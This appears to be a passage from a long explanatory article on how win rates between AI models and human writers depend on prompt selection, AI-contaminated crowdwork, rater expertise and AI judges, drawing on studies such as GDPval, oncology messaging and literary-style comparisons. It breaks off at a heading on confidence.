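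AI-written answers among the "human" answers tend to pull the model's win rate toward 50%. Suppose a model beats genuine human answers 60% of the time, but 30% of the "human" answers come from an AI that writes about as well as the model. The model wins half of those comparisons, so its overall win rate falls to 57%. With a 40% win rate against real writers, its overall rate would instead rise to 43%.

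Removing answers suspected of being AI-written can introduce a different error. A researcher who discards every polished, well-organized answer will lose some of the best human writers along with the AI text, and the model will then be compared with a weaker human standard. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written text, the most common warning signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and only five had used automatic detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human and AI text apart in this setting. They recommend publishing the exclusion rules and comparing the results before and after filtering.

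Prevention is better but also incomplete. Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem and taken precautions, commonly warning against AI use, but still found AI-written text. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions to test countermeasures. The countermeasures significantly reduced AI use but did not end it. Researchers can also record keystrokes, as *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* did with 928 Prolific participants in 2025. For a comparison that needs only a few hundred answers, the safest choice is probably to have a small group write under supervision.

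Raters can also have an AI do their work, and a choice between A and B has no writing style to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check based on agreement between raters. The researcher has an AI model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, two attentive raters should give matching answers more often when they judge the same question than when they judge different ones. Raters who only copied the AI would show no such difference. In tests on two sets of subjective judgments, the method worked best when the researcher used the same AI model as the raters.

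Some researchers may prefer to let the writers use AI, since many people now write that way at work. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that studies that allow this should record which tool each writer used, what kind of help they used it for, and how much they relied on it. Researchers should then describe the win rate as a comparison between the model and people using AI.

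## Which prompts are asked

The choice of prompts can decide whether the model or the human writers win. Suppose a model beats a group of writers on 65% of easy prompts and 35% of hard ones. If 70% of the test prompts are easy, the model's overall win rate is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35%, or 56%. If only 30% are easy, its win rate falls to 44%, even with the same writers and raters.

Each figure is a correct average for its own mix of prompts and is useful to someone whose requests come in roughly that mix. If a researcher publishes the 65% and the 35% separately, readers can calculate an average for their own mix, unless it includes a kind of prompt that the test left out.

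Calling a prompt "easy" or "hard" is also shorthand, because the win rate depends on how much harder the prompt is for one side than for the other. A person can easily say whether five is greater than seven, but Anthropic's 2022 model had trouble with the question. Most writers would need an afternoon to summarize every major theory of inflation, while a language model would need a few seconds.

### Four places to get prompts

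Anthropic's writers supplied both the questions and the answers. Prompts written this way over-represent general questions with short answers the writer already knows. Such questions should help the writer, but they may help the model more, as Anthropic's researchers suspected of their "softball questions". A writer is also unlikely to invent a user who is confused or leaves out relevant facts.

If crowdworkers write the prompts, the writers who answer them can't stick to comfortable topics. But crowdworkers usually have no real problem to solve, so their prompts probably over-represent general knowledge questions and small writing jobs that need no documents or background. Such prompts favor a model that knows a little about everything over a writer who has to answer questions on any subject. Researchers can reverse this advantage by asking crowdworkers to look for the model's mistakes.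 They can also ask for provocative prompts that test for harm.

Prompts from real users describe real problems, but describe them badly. They also over-represent whatever people already bring to the service the prompts come from. A sample of chatbot requests probably favors the chatbot, because people stop asking it to do tasks they have learned it is bad at. Messages to a doctor favor the doctor, because patients write them for someone who may already know their case.

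Researchers can also take tasks from professional work. These tasks have practical value and often need specialist knowledge, which helps the human expert. But a task has to be self-contained before a researcher can give it to a model, so these collections over-represent work that one person can do alone from written instructions, which helps the model.

### Messages from cancer patients

A study of doctors' replies to cancer patients shows how much the kind of question can matter, even when all the questions come from real users. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues collected 4,257 records of written consultations from 17 oncologists in China. (The first author is not the Bai of Anthropic's paper.) They gave the patients' messages to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and compared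 its replies with the oncologists' own.

One researcher sorted the records into two groups. In 2,364, the patient wanted an explanation, such as what a scan result meant. In the other 1,893, the patient wanted help with a decision, such as which treatment to choose. Records with both kinds of request went into the decision group.

Twenty cancer patients then read the replies in random order, and two patients scored each reply for completeness and trustworthiness on a five-point scale. On the requests for explanation, the doctors' and GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly on either measure. The patients rated about 78% of the replies from each as at least moderately trustworthy.

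The requests for decisions gave a very different result. Patients rated 93% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's (960 of 1,893; the paper's abstract misprints 960 as 860).

Pooling the requests for explanation with the requests for decisions gives 85% for the doctors and 66% for GPT-4 on trustworthiness, which describes neither group of requests well. A researcher who collected only requests for explanation could have reported that GPT-4 matched the doctors, and one who collected only requests for decisions would have reported that it did much worse.

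Part of the difference between the groups comes from what the doctors already knew. Some of the patients were already under the doctor's care and often left out their history because the doctor knew it. Bai, Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports nausea and a poor appetite. The doctor knows about the patient's chemotherapy and considers whether it is the cause, while the chatbot is given only the symptoms and may suggest a change of diet. GPT-4 also could not ask about anything the patient had left out, because the researchers fed it the patient's side of a finished conversation.

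GPT-4 also made mistakes when it had the patient's history. In another of the researchers' examples, a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, and GPT-4 attributed the pain to a muscle or bone problem. A doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread.

Three oncologists also checked the replies and found a much smaller gap. They judged 98.0% of the doctors' replies about decisions fully accurate, and 96.9% of GPT-4's. Bai, Wang and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but a standard chi-square test on their printed counts gives about a 9% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance. The patients' distrust of GPT-4 on decisions therefore came mostly from something other than errors the oncologists could identify.

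The comparison is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot could take over a doctor's inbox, since messages there would leave out the same facts, but it is a poor way to judge how well the chatbot would serve a stranger who explains the whole case.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects professional tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total wages among those done mostly on a computer.

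OpenAI hired professionals from each occupation, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn work they had done into test tasks. Each task consists of a request, any files needed, and the finished work, called a deliverable. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. The professionals estimated that the released tasks took about seven hours each on average.

In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to managing reservations for a type of club housing. The request comes with one document listing the steps and another containing the screenshots. It specifies a PDF that looks professionally branded and works both on screen and in print. The task is far more demanding than Anthropic's question about fracking, and the brief is much more precise than those most employees get.

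In GDPval, as in Anthropic's comparison, the professionals wrote requests that they had, in effect, already answered. OpenAI reduced the risk of unfair requests by having other people review every task, five times on average. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could do the task with the information provided.

OpenAI showed other experts in the occupation the request, the files and the unlabeled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model produced three deliverables for each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

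Even careful expert graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if graders had picked winners by coin toss.

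OpenAI also built an automated grader from its GPT-5 model. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers still recommended expert grading, partly because the automated grader did worse when grading capable OpenAI models. They cited earlier research finding that models often favor their own answers.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues also called this share "just over half" in the October 2025 paper, but changed the wording to "just under half" in a later version, so 47.6% is the right figure.

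The phrase "won or tied" gives the model full credit for ties. If a model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%, both the model and its human opponent have won or tied 60%. A model that scores 50% has therefore won less often than the professional, unless there were no ties. Claude's score of 47.6% means that its work lost to the professional's in 52.4% of comparisons.

Averages over the 220 tasks also hide large differences. The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, and did much worse in some other sectors. All the models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text, so OpenAI might have ranked its own model first if it had included more plain-text tasks.

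### When the request says less

Patwardhan and colleagues left physical work out of GDPval, along with any task that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, specialized commercial software or communication with other people. These exclusions remove much of what an experienced employee is good at. Answering the cancer patients' messages comes close to being an excluded task, since the doctors' main advantage was knowing things about their patients that weren't in the messages.

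The researchers also tested prompts with less guidance, cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and the researchers observed that it struggled to work out the missing context. They ran this test on an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates can't be subtracted from those in the main results.

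This supports the suspicion that detailed prompts make models look better than they are. However, the experts who graded GDPval considered 89% of the tasks well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. They thought only about 3% had too much detail. Professionals may get better briefs than outsiders imagine, or people who already know a job may find any brief for it clear.

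The comparison is also limited because only the model had to work from the shorter prompts. The professionals produced their deliverables from the original tasks, whose context they knew. A fairer test would give the shorter prompt to a second professional who had never seen the task. That person would probably do worse too, though people at work can usually ask for missing context.

### The scores since 2025

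Models improved quickly on GDPval in 2026, but OpenAI became less clear about who graded them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in their 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons with industry experts. The poster describes both the blinded expert comparisons and the experimental automated grader.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports the highest published figure, 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not say whether people or a model graded the work.

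In June, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, told a European Central Bank forum that the newest models match or beat people in about 80% of cases. According to the Portuguese news report *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (ECO, 2026), he stressed that the figure covers selected office tasks, not whole occupations, and described the grader as either human or automatic. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes scores from GDPval's public leaderboard, describes the graders as blinded experts.

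This uncertainty matters because the automated grader was weakest on the work of capable OpenAI models, and GPT-5.5 is one. If a model graded the April results, small gaps such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 deserve little weight. But the overall rise, from 47.6% to 84.9% in under seven months, is too large to dismiss in this way. With Claude Opus 4.7 also above 80%, it is strong evidence that models became much better at these tasks.

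In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reported that GPT-5.6, released in July, had outperformed GPT-5.5 on GDPval overall, though the margin varied by type of work. The report gives no new win rate against professionals.

The report is mainly about how businesses use OpenAI's most capable models, but it also compares that use with gains on GDPval. OpenAI's researchers grouped GDPval's tasks by business department, such as engineering or marketing, and checked whether departments with larger GDPval gains also increased their use of these models faster. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 19 departments, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size, so the result is weak evidence that GDPval's tasks resemble the work people bring to these models.

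*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), by an outside group, mainly measures how much useful work models do for the energy they consume. It also uses the same 220 tasks to compare the output of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with work by experts who had no AI help and experts who used AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as the unassisted ones.

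That study used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rather than people, to compare the deliverables. The researchers checked 32 of its verdicts on GLM 5.2 against those of human experts, and 23 (72%) agreed. OpenAI found about the same level of agreement between two experts, but the researchers used a simpler measure of agreement, and 32 verdicts is a small sample.

### Whose work counts

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by economic output and wages, which was a judgment about which tasks matter. The released set has five tasks for each of the 44 occupations, so a concierge's work counts as much as a software developer's. Zeinali and colleagues instead weighted the occupations by the size of each sector and the number of people each occupation employs. Their weighting makes more sense for someone interested in the economy as a whole, while someone who runs a hotel would learn more from the concierge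 tasks alone.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx*, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake. They expect most of the early revenue from AI to come from a few fields where the most capable models quickly pay for themselves. Their test therefore covers areas such as chip design, biology, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance.

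The best model scored 12% when SemiAnalysis released GDPx on November 2, 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November 26. One of the fields GDPx omits is government, where the strongest models had come closer to the professionals in GDPval than in most other fields. Leaving out such work tends to make models look less capable.

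Kan and colleagues' choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, since a test that most models pass can't distinguish between them. But that is a poor reason to use it to compare models with people at ordinary work. OpenAI's selection suits that comparison better, although it covers only the better-paid and mostly digital part of such work.

### A standard that doesn't depend on a rival

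Researchers can also check each answer against a fixed list of requirements instead of comparing it with a human's. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a test of this kind, released in September 2026, with 70 spreadsheet requests written by professionals in 13 fields. Each request comes with about 11 criteria on average, and an AI judge that can open the spreadsheet decides whether the answer meets them. An answer passes only if it meets every one.

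Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 20 model configurations tested, passing 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only about 10%, although OpenAI had reported that it won or tied 67.3% of its GDPval comparisons.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's two results are compatible because the tests have different standards for success. In GDPval, a deliverable with a mistake can still win if the professional's is worse or looks less polished, whereas in GDP.xlsx one mistake is enough to fail. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, and its failures were independent, it would pass only about 40% of the time, so a low pass rate can occur even when answers are mostly right. For some jobs, such as listing every tenant whose rent is about to change, a mostly right answer is useless.

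Each GDP.xlsx author began with a kind of work in which AI models had already failed them, so GDP.xlsx over-represents the models' weaknesses, whereas Anthropic's writers probably over-represented their strengths. The 38.3% therefore does not estimate how often Gemini 4 Argon would succeed with an average office spreadsheet.

The requests are also short, and most give no hint of where to look. One is for the location and number of a power cabinet in a workbook with about 16,000 filled cells, where the cabinet's label appears only in a diagram pasted onto one sheet. Another is for the tenancies whose rent will change in the next three years. Muse Spark 1.3, one of the models tested, missed three tenancies that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. These were listed on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. GDPval's full-length prompts often include directions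 to this sort of information, but OpenAI removed those directions for its test with less context.

A fixed standard has a clear advantage over a human reference because the result doesn't depend on whether the expert was careful or tired, and it can't improve just because the researchers hired worse writers. But the pass rate doesn't measure how people compare with the models. A professional given an hour with the same workbook might also overlook the filtered row, and could score well above or well below 38.3%.

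## Who does the judging

Different raters can reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers. Researchers usually choose crowdworkers, subject experts or the people the answer is meant for. For its 2022 comparison, Anthropic used crowdworkers it had selected for how well they wrote.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic found its crowdworkers on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small paid online tasks. The MTurk workers lived in the United States and held the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but spot-checks suggested their work was considerably worse.

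At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied around 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues read these workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, guessing that someone who writes well and raises interesting topics will also be good at judging replies. They eventually had about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each website. The MTurk half supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task.

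A finding that crowdworkers preferred the model may reflect the tastes of a few dozen people. Bai and colleagues don't report how many crowdworkers ranked the writers' replies.

A more common way to select raters is to check whether their choices match those of other raters or the researchers. Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Choosing between two replies is harder in more sophisticated conversations, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. This is a good reason not to drop raters for disagreeing, but it left Anthropic with little evidence that its crowdworkers judged well.

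The researchers later checked their own choices against the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs of replies. The two groups chose the same reply about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects, including the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues. They suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, because their preference model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. For comparison, the professionals who graded GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time.

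### What 63% agreement means for a 56% win rate

A 56% win rate can occur with almost any level of agreement between raters. An agreement rate of 63% therefore doesn't show that the win rate is mostly noise, even though 63% is much closer to chance (50%) than to full agreement.

The same win rate can mean different things depending on how often raters agree. If many raters each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, they might all prefer the model's reply in the same 56 pairs and the writer's in the other 44. The win rate is then 56% with full agreement, and the model is clearly better on some prompts and clearly worse on others, so a user would want to know which. The win rate is also 56% if the raters split 56 to 44 on every pair, but then the model is slightly more appealing on all the prompts. In that case, two raters both pick the model 31.4% of the time (0.56 × 0.56) and both pick the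 writer 19.4% of the time (0.44 × 0.44), so they agree on about 51% of pairs. Agreement would be about 63% if roughly three in four raters picked the same reply in every pair.

Random mistakes don't create a lead either. A rater who picks without reading helps both sides equally and pulls the result toward 50%. If crowdworkers differed from a careful judge only through random slips, on 37% of pairs, an observed win rate of 56% would mean that the careful judge preferred the model 73% of the time:

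0.63 × 73% + 0.37 × 27% ≈ 56%

The disagreements between crowdworkers and a careful judge may not be random. Suppose the crowdworkers prefer the model in 56 of 100 pairs and the careful judge disagrees with them on 37. If the crowdworkers chose the model in all 37, perhaps because they liked its tidy layout, the careful judge prefers the model in only 19 pairs. If they chose the writer in all 37, the careful judge prefers the model in 93. Neither extreme is likely, but an agreement rate of 63% is compatible with both. To narrow the range, researchers have to count how many of the 37 pairs the crowdworkers gave to the model and how many to the writer.

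Anthropic's 320 pairs came from its ordinary test data, in which models wrote both replies, and Bai and colleagues give no agreement figure for the comparison with human writers. The researchers' own choices are also an imperfect standard, since they had built the models and had views about what a good reply looked like.

### Trained readers and general readers

The clearest evidence that the choice of raters can reverse a result comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 trained readers and 516 general readers judge the same passages. The trained readers came from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, and the general readers, all born in the United States or Britain, came from Prolific.

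The trained readers also wrote the human passages, for $75 each and with no time limit. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

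Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without labels, and said which was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and said which imitation was closer to it in style. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, making 10,920 judgments in total.

| Passages and question | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | Share choosing AI | Agreement (kappa) |
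|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | Trained | 0.13 | 26.5% | 0.41 |
| Prompted AI, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted AI, style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
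| Fine-tuned AI, style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios need care. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers chose the AI passage a share p of the time, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Converting back to a percentage requires taking the square root first. The square root of 5.42 is 2.33, and 2.33 / 3.33 gives 70%, the probability printed in the paper. Skipping the square root would inflate the answer to 84%. The paper describes the trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, which is easy to misread as odds of up to eight to one. On quality, these readers chose the human passage 73.5% of the time, or odds of a little under three to one.

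Even so, the two groups were about 30 points apart on the same passages. A researcher who recruited only general readers would have reported that prompted AI models wrote better than trained writers, while one who recruited only trained readers would have reported that the models wrote much worse. Fine-tuning the models increased both groups' preference for the AI passages, and general readers still preferred them by the wider margin.

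Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 on the quality of prompted AI means that two of them picked the same passage only about 55% of the time, so one reader's choice did little to predict another's. But carelessness alone would have produced a 50% win rate, and the general readers' 57% over 2,850 judgments is too far from 50% to be chance. The researchers had also excluded people who rushed or who used AI to write the required explanations of their choices. The general readers shared a weak leaning toward the AI passages, much like the raters in the earlier example who split 56 to 44 on every pair.

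The trained readers agreed with each other far more, perhaps because they were better at telling good writing from bad, but perhaps because writing programs teach similar tastes. They never judged their own passages, but they judged those of people with the same training and may have favored human writing when they recognized it. Their later preference for fine-tuned AI is evidence against this bias, but it isn't decisive. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so readers who favored human writing would probably have found the fine-tuned passages harder to spot.

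The general readers' result has some outside support. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

### Doctors and patients

In medicine, experts and laypeople can differ on facts as well as taste. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of answers to 263 questions from a Chinese advice book for people with inflammatory bowel disease. One set was the book's own, written mostly by specialist doctors, and the other came from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in September 2023. Three physicians and three patients judged every pair without labels and chose ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time, a statistical tie.

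The raters also scored each answer on a five-point scale for several qualities. The physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. The patients rated the doctors' answers as more empathetic, but the physicians saw no difference in empathy. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality.

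The physicians' verdict on accuracy is less certain than the patients' preference, which was statistically much stronger. Chance would produce a gap as large as the physicians' about 2% of the time, and Yan and colleagues had dismissed another result at 3% because they were running so many tests. Each group had only three people, so either group's result could reflect a few individuals' habits, and the three physicians also co-wrote the paper.

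Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to check what they read, which seems likely. One of the physicians complained that ChatGPT's answers were superficial and showed little understanding of how well drugs work or when doctors should monitor their effects. A patient could easily miss these faults.

However, experienced patients had used their own knowledge to help write the book's answers to 20 of the questions, mostly about psychological difficulties, and the book did significantly better than ChatGPT on those.

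Raters with different amounts of training can also agree almost completely. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about medicines that staff, nearly all physicians, had sent to an advice service at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Three physicians, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, compared the service's answers with those of GPT-3.5. They preferred the service's answers in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of cases respectively, and chose GPT-3.5's in only 3 of 210 comparisons.

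The physicians agreed much less about what was wrong with the answers. The most experienced physician found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, the least experienced in 32, and the one in between in 23. The most experienced also found errors in 12 of the service's answers, compared with 4 and 5 for the others, though some of these "errors" were omissions. A year of medical practice was enough to choose a winner because the gap was so large, but the error counts depended heavily on who did the rating.

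The near-unanimous preference probably overstates the gap somewhat. The raters were study authors, and they correctly identified ChatGPT's answers almost every time, even though the answers had no labels. ChatGPT also answered in seconds, in German and without any special instructions. The service's staff typically took between half an hour and two hours, and a senior physician approved each of their answers. But some of ChatGPT's mistakes were serious regardless of who was judging, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

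Both medical studies tested a model from 2023, so their win rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the studies are still useful evidence about raters. Laypeople are not always more generous judges than experts. In Bai, Wang and colleagues' study of messages from cancer patients, patients trusted GPT-4's advice on decisions far less than the doctors' advice, while oncologists found almost no difference in accuracy.

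### When ordinary readers are the right judges

Who should judge a text depends on its purpose. A leaflet about bowel disease has to be correct, and physicians are better placed to judge that. It should also make patients feel understood, and only patients can report whether it does. If patients find an answer cold and physicians find it warm, the patients' ratings of warmth are the ones that should count.

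The right judges of taste also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that college-educated general readers are closer to the book-buying public than writing graduates are. A publisher who wants to predict sales should therefore pay more attention to the general readers, while the editor of a literary magazine has reason to prefer the writing graduates. A fair objection to relying on general readers is that taste improves with practice, and that a phrase that pleases someone in a 450-word passage may grate by the third chapter. A test with short passages can't answer that objection.

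Readers are also fairly good judges of clarity. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions revised by an AI model. Raters tended to prefer the revised versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original for a substantial share of texts. They were more divided on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favoring the human text and others strongly favoring the AI version.

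An expert has little basis for overruling readers who find a paragraph clearer. Those readers may still have misunderstood it, which a researcher could check by asking them to explain the finding in their own words. But a text deserves trust only if its claims hold up, and readers' impressions are weak evidence of that.

People are also the best judges of whether a reply meets their own needs. A user who asks for a short answer and gets six paragraphs knows that the reply isn't what they asked for. This is one of the best arguments for using lay raters, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's comparison with writers, because neither the crowdworkers nor any other real user had asked the questions. The crowdworkers generally had no expertise in fracking and no particular wish to learn about it. They could judge whether a reply was readable and seemed to answer the question, but not whether it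 met a user's needs.

Lay approval is weakest as evidence when a mistake takes training to spot or causes trouble only later, as with a drug dose or a contract clause. Experts are the obvious alternative, but they are expensive, so studies use few of them. Some, like the trained writers and the Hannover physicians, are also judging a machine that competes with their profession. Experts can also forget what a beginner doesn't know.

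Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking each group only what it is qualified to answer. For the leaflet, physicians would check the facts, and patients would say whether they understood it and found it considerate. The researchers should then report the two results separately, because in a single win rate, high ratings from patients could offset dangerous errors that physicians found.

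### AI models as judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained experts $75 for every ten judgments of quality. An AI model can make the same ten judgments in seconds for very little money, but its choices may not be an adequate substitute for people's.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests AI judges on an AI coach for dental hygiene, summarizes the earlier evidence. Strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, but agreement varied with the task and the people's expertise. In one study it cites, two small models gave highly consistent scores, but these correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

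*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for AI judges. It tests whether assistants help people stay in control of their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions or correcting misinformation. The researchers had 468 crowdworkers score 900 replies, with about five people scoring each reply, and compared their scores with those of o3, an OpenAI model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the crowdworkers' average score was 0.58, while a typical crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

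An average opinion is easier to match than any one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out. A consistent judge can therefore come closer to the average than most of the people who produced it. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the crowdworkers' judgments as the truth, and when they reviewed disagreements between the crowdworkers and o3, they tended to side with o3. Similarly, Anthropic found in 2022 that its largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than crowdworkers did, although it had learned from those crowdworkers' choices.

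An AI judge may therefore adequately replace a single crowdworker for comparing assistants with each other. Sturgeon and colleagues tested only replies from AI models, so their study could not show whether o3 would judge human writers fairly.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, tested this more directly. Nine teaching assistants on a programming course and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on students' explanations of short pieces of code. Three of the researchers scored all 360 pieces of feedback on five criteria without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them too. The researchers gave identical scores about 80% of the time, while o1 matched a given researcher about 70% of the time. The researchers had practiced together on 60 examples and o1 had not, which may explain part of the gap.

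Compared with the researchers, o1 gave its own feedback higher scores and the teaching assistants' feedback lower ones. The researchers also scored o1 higher on average, at 8.5 out of 10 against about 7.9 for the teaching assistants, though two of the nine assistants beat it. The bias exaggerated a real difference, but it could have changed which side scored higher if the averages had been closer.

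An AI judge may still favor AI texts when it wrote none of them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 from five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a blind survey, 115 people rated the stories on 11 qualities. The two sets differed significantly only in authenticity and detail, and the AI stories scored higher on both. Meta's Llama 3.3, which wrote none of the stories, scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

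Llama gave every AI story full marks for six of the qualities, including originality and creativity, so a human story could at best tie on those qualities. Llama's scores for the human stories were not much use either. They correlated only modestly with people's scores for detail (0.31, where 1 is perfect) and essentially not at all for surprise (0.01).

Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is more accurate to call it a preference for AI-written text in general. That fits earlier research, cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, that linked judges' favoritism to how familiar the text is to them.

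The study has two weaknesses. The researchers tried only one judge, Llama 3.3, which was already an old model by 2026, so newer models may do better. The human survey may also have understated the difference between the two sets of stories. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so many participants may have been comparing AI-written stories with human stories translated by AI.

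AI judges, like lay raters, can miss flaws that experts catch. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI models' answers to the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it largely overlooked legal and logical weaknesses that the human examiners pointed out, and it gave inflated marks for substance. Its marks for style and language were close to the examiners' marks. An AI judge like this one cannot replace experts in a comparison that depends on expertise.

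Researchers can test a judge before relying on it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed either the answer or the criterion, which should change the verdict if the judge is applying the criterion to the answer. The verdict often stayed the same. They could also partly predict the judges' verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone.

For comparisons with human writers, researchers should also check the judge against people on pairs that include human text, and count how many disagreements favor each side. Suppose people prefer the model's answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and an AI judge agrees with them on 80, about the same rate as in the early chat studies. If the judge chose the model's answer in all 20 of the other pairs, the model's measured win rate would be 70%, even though people consider it no better than the writers.

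## How length, confidence and recognisable style sway a choice

Raters of every kind notice an answer's length, layout and tone before they check its content. These cues can affect their choice, and so can a guess about who wrote the answer. To test whether a cue affects choices, researchers run experiments that change it while trying to keep the content the same. They also analyze large sets of existing choices to estimate how well a cue predicts the winning answer after accounting for other differences. Experiments give better evidence of cause, but it is hard to change how an answer sounds without also changing what it says.

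### Confidence

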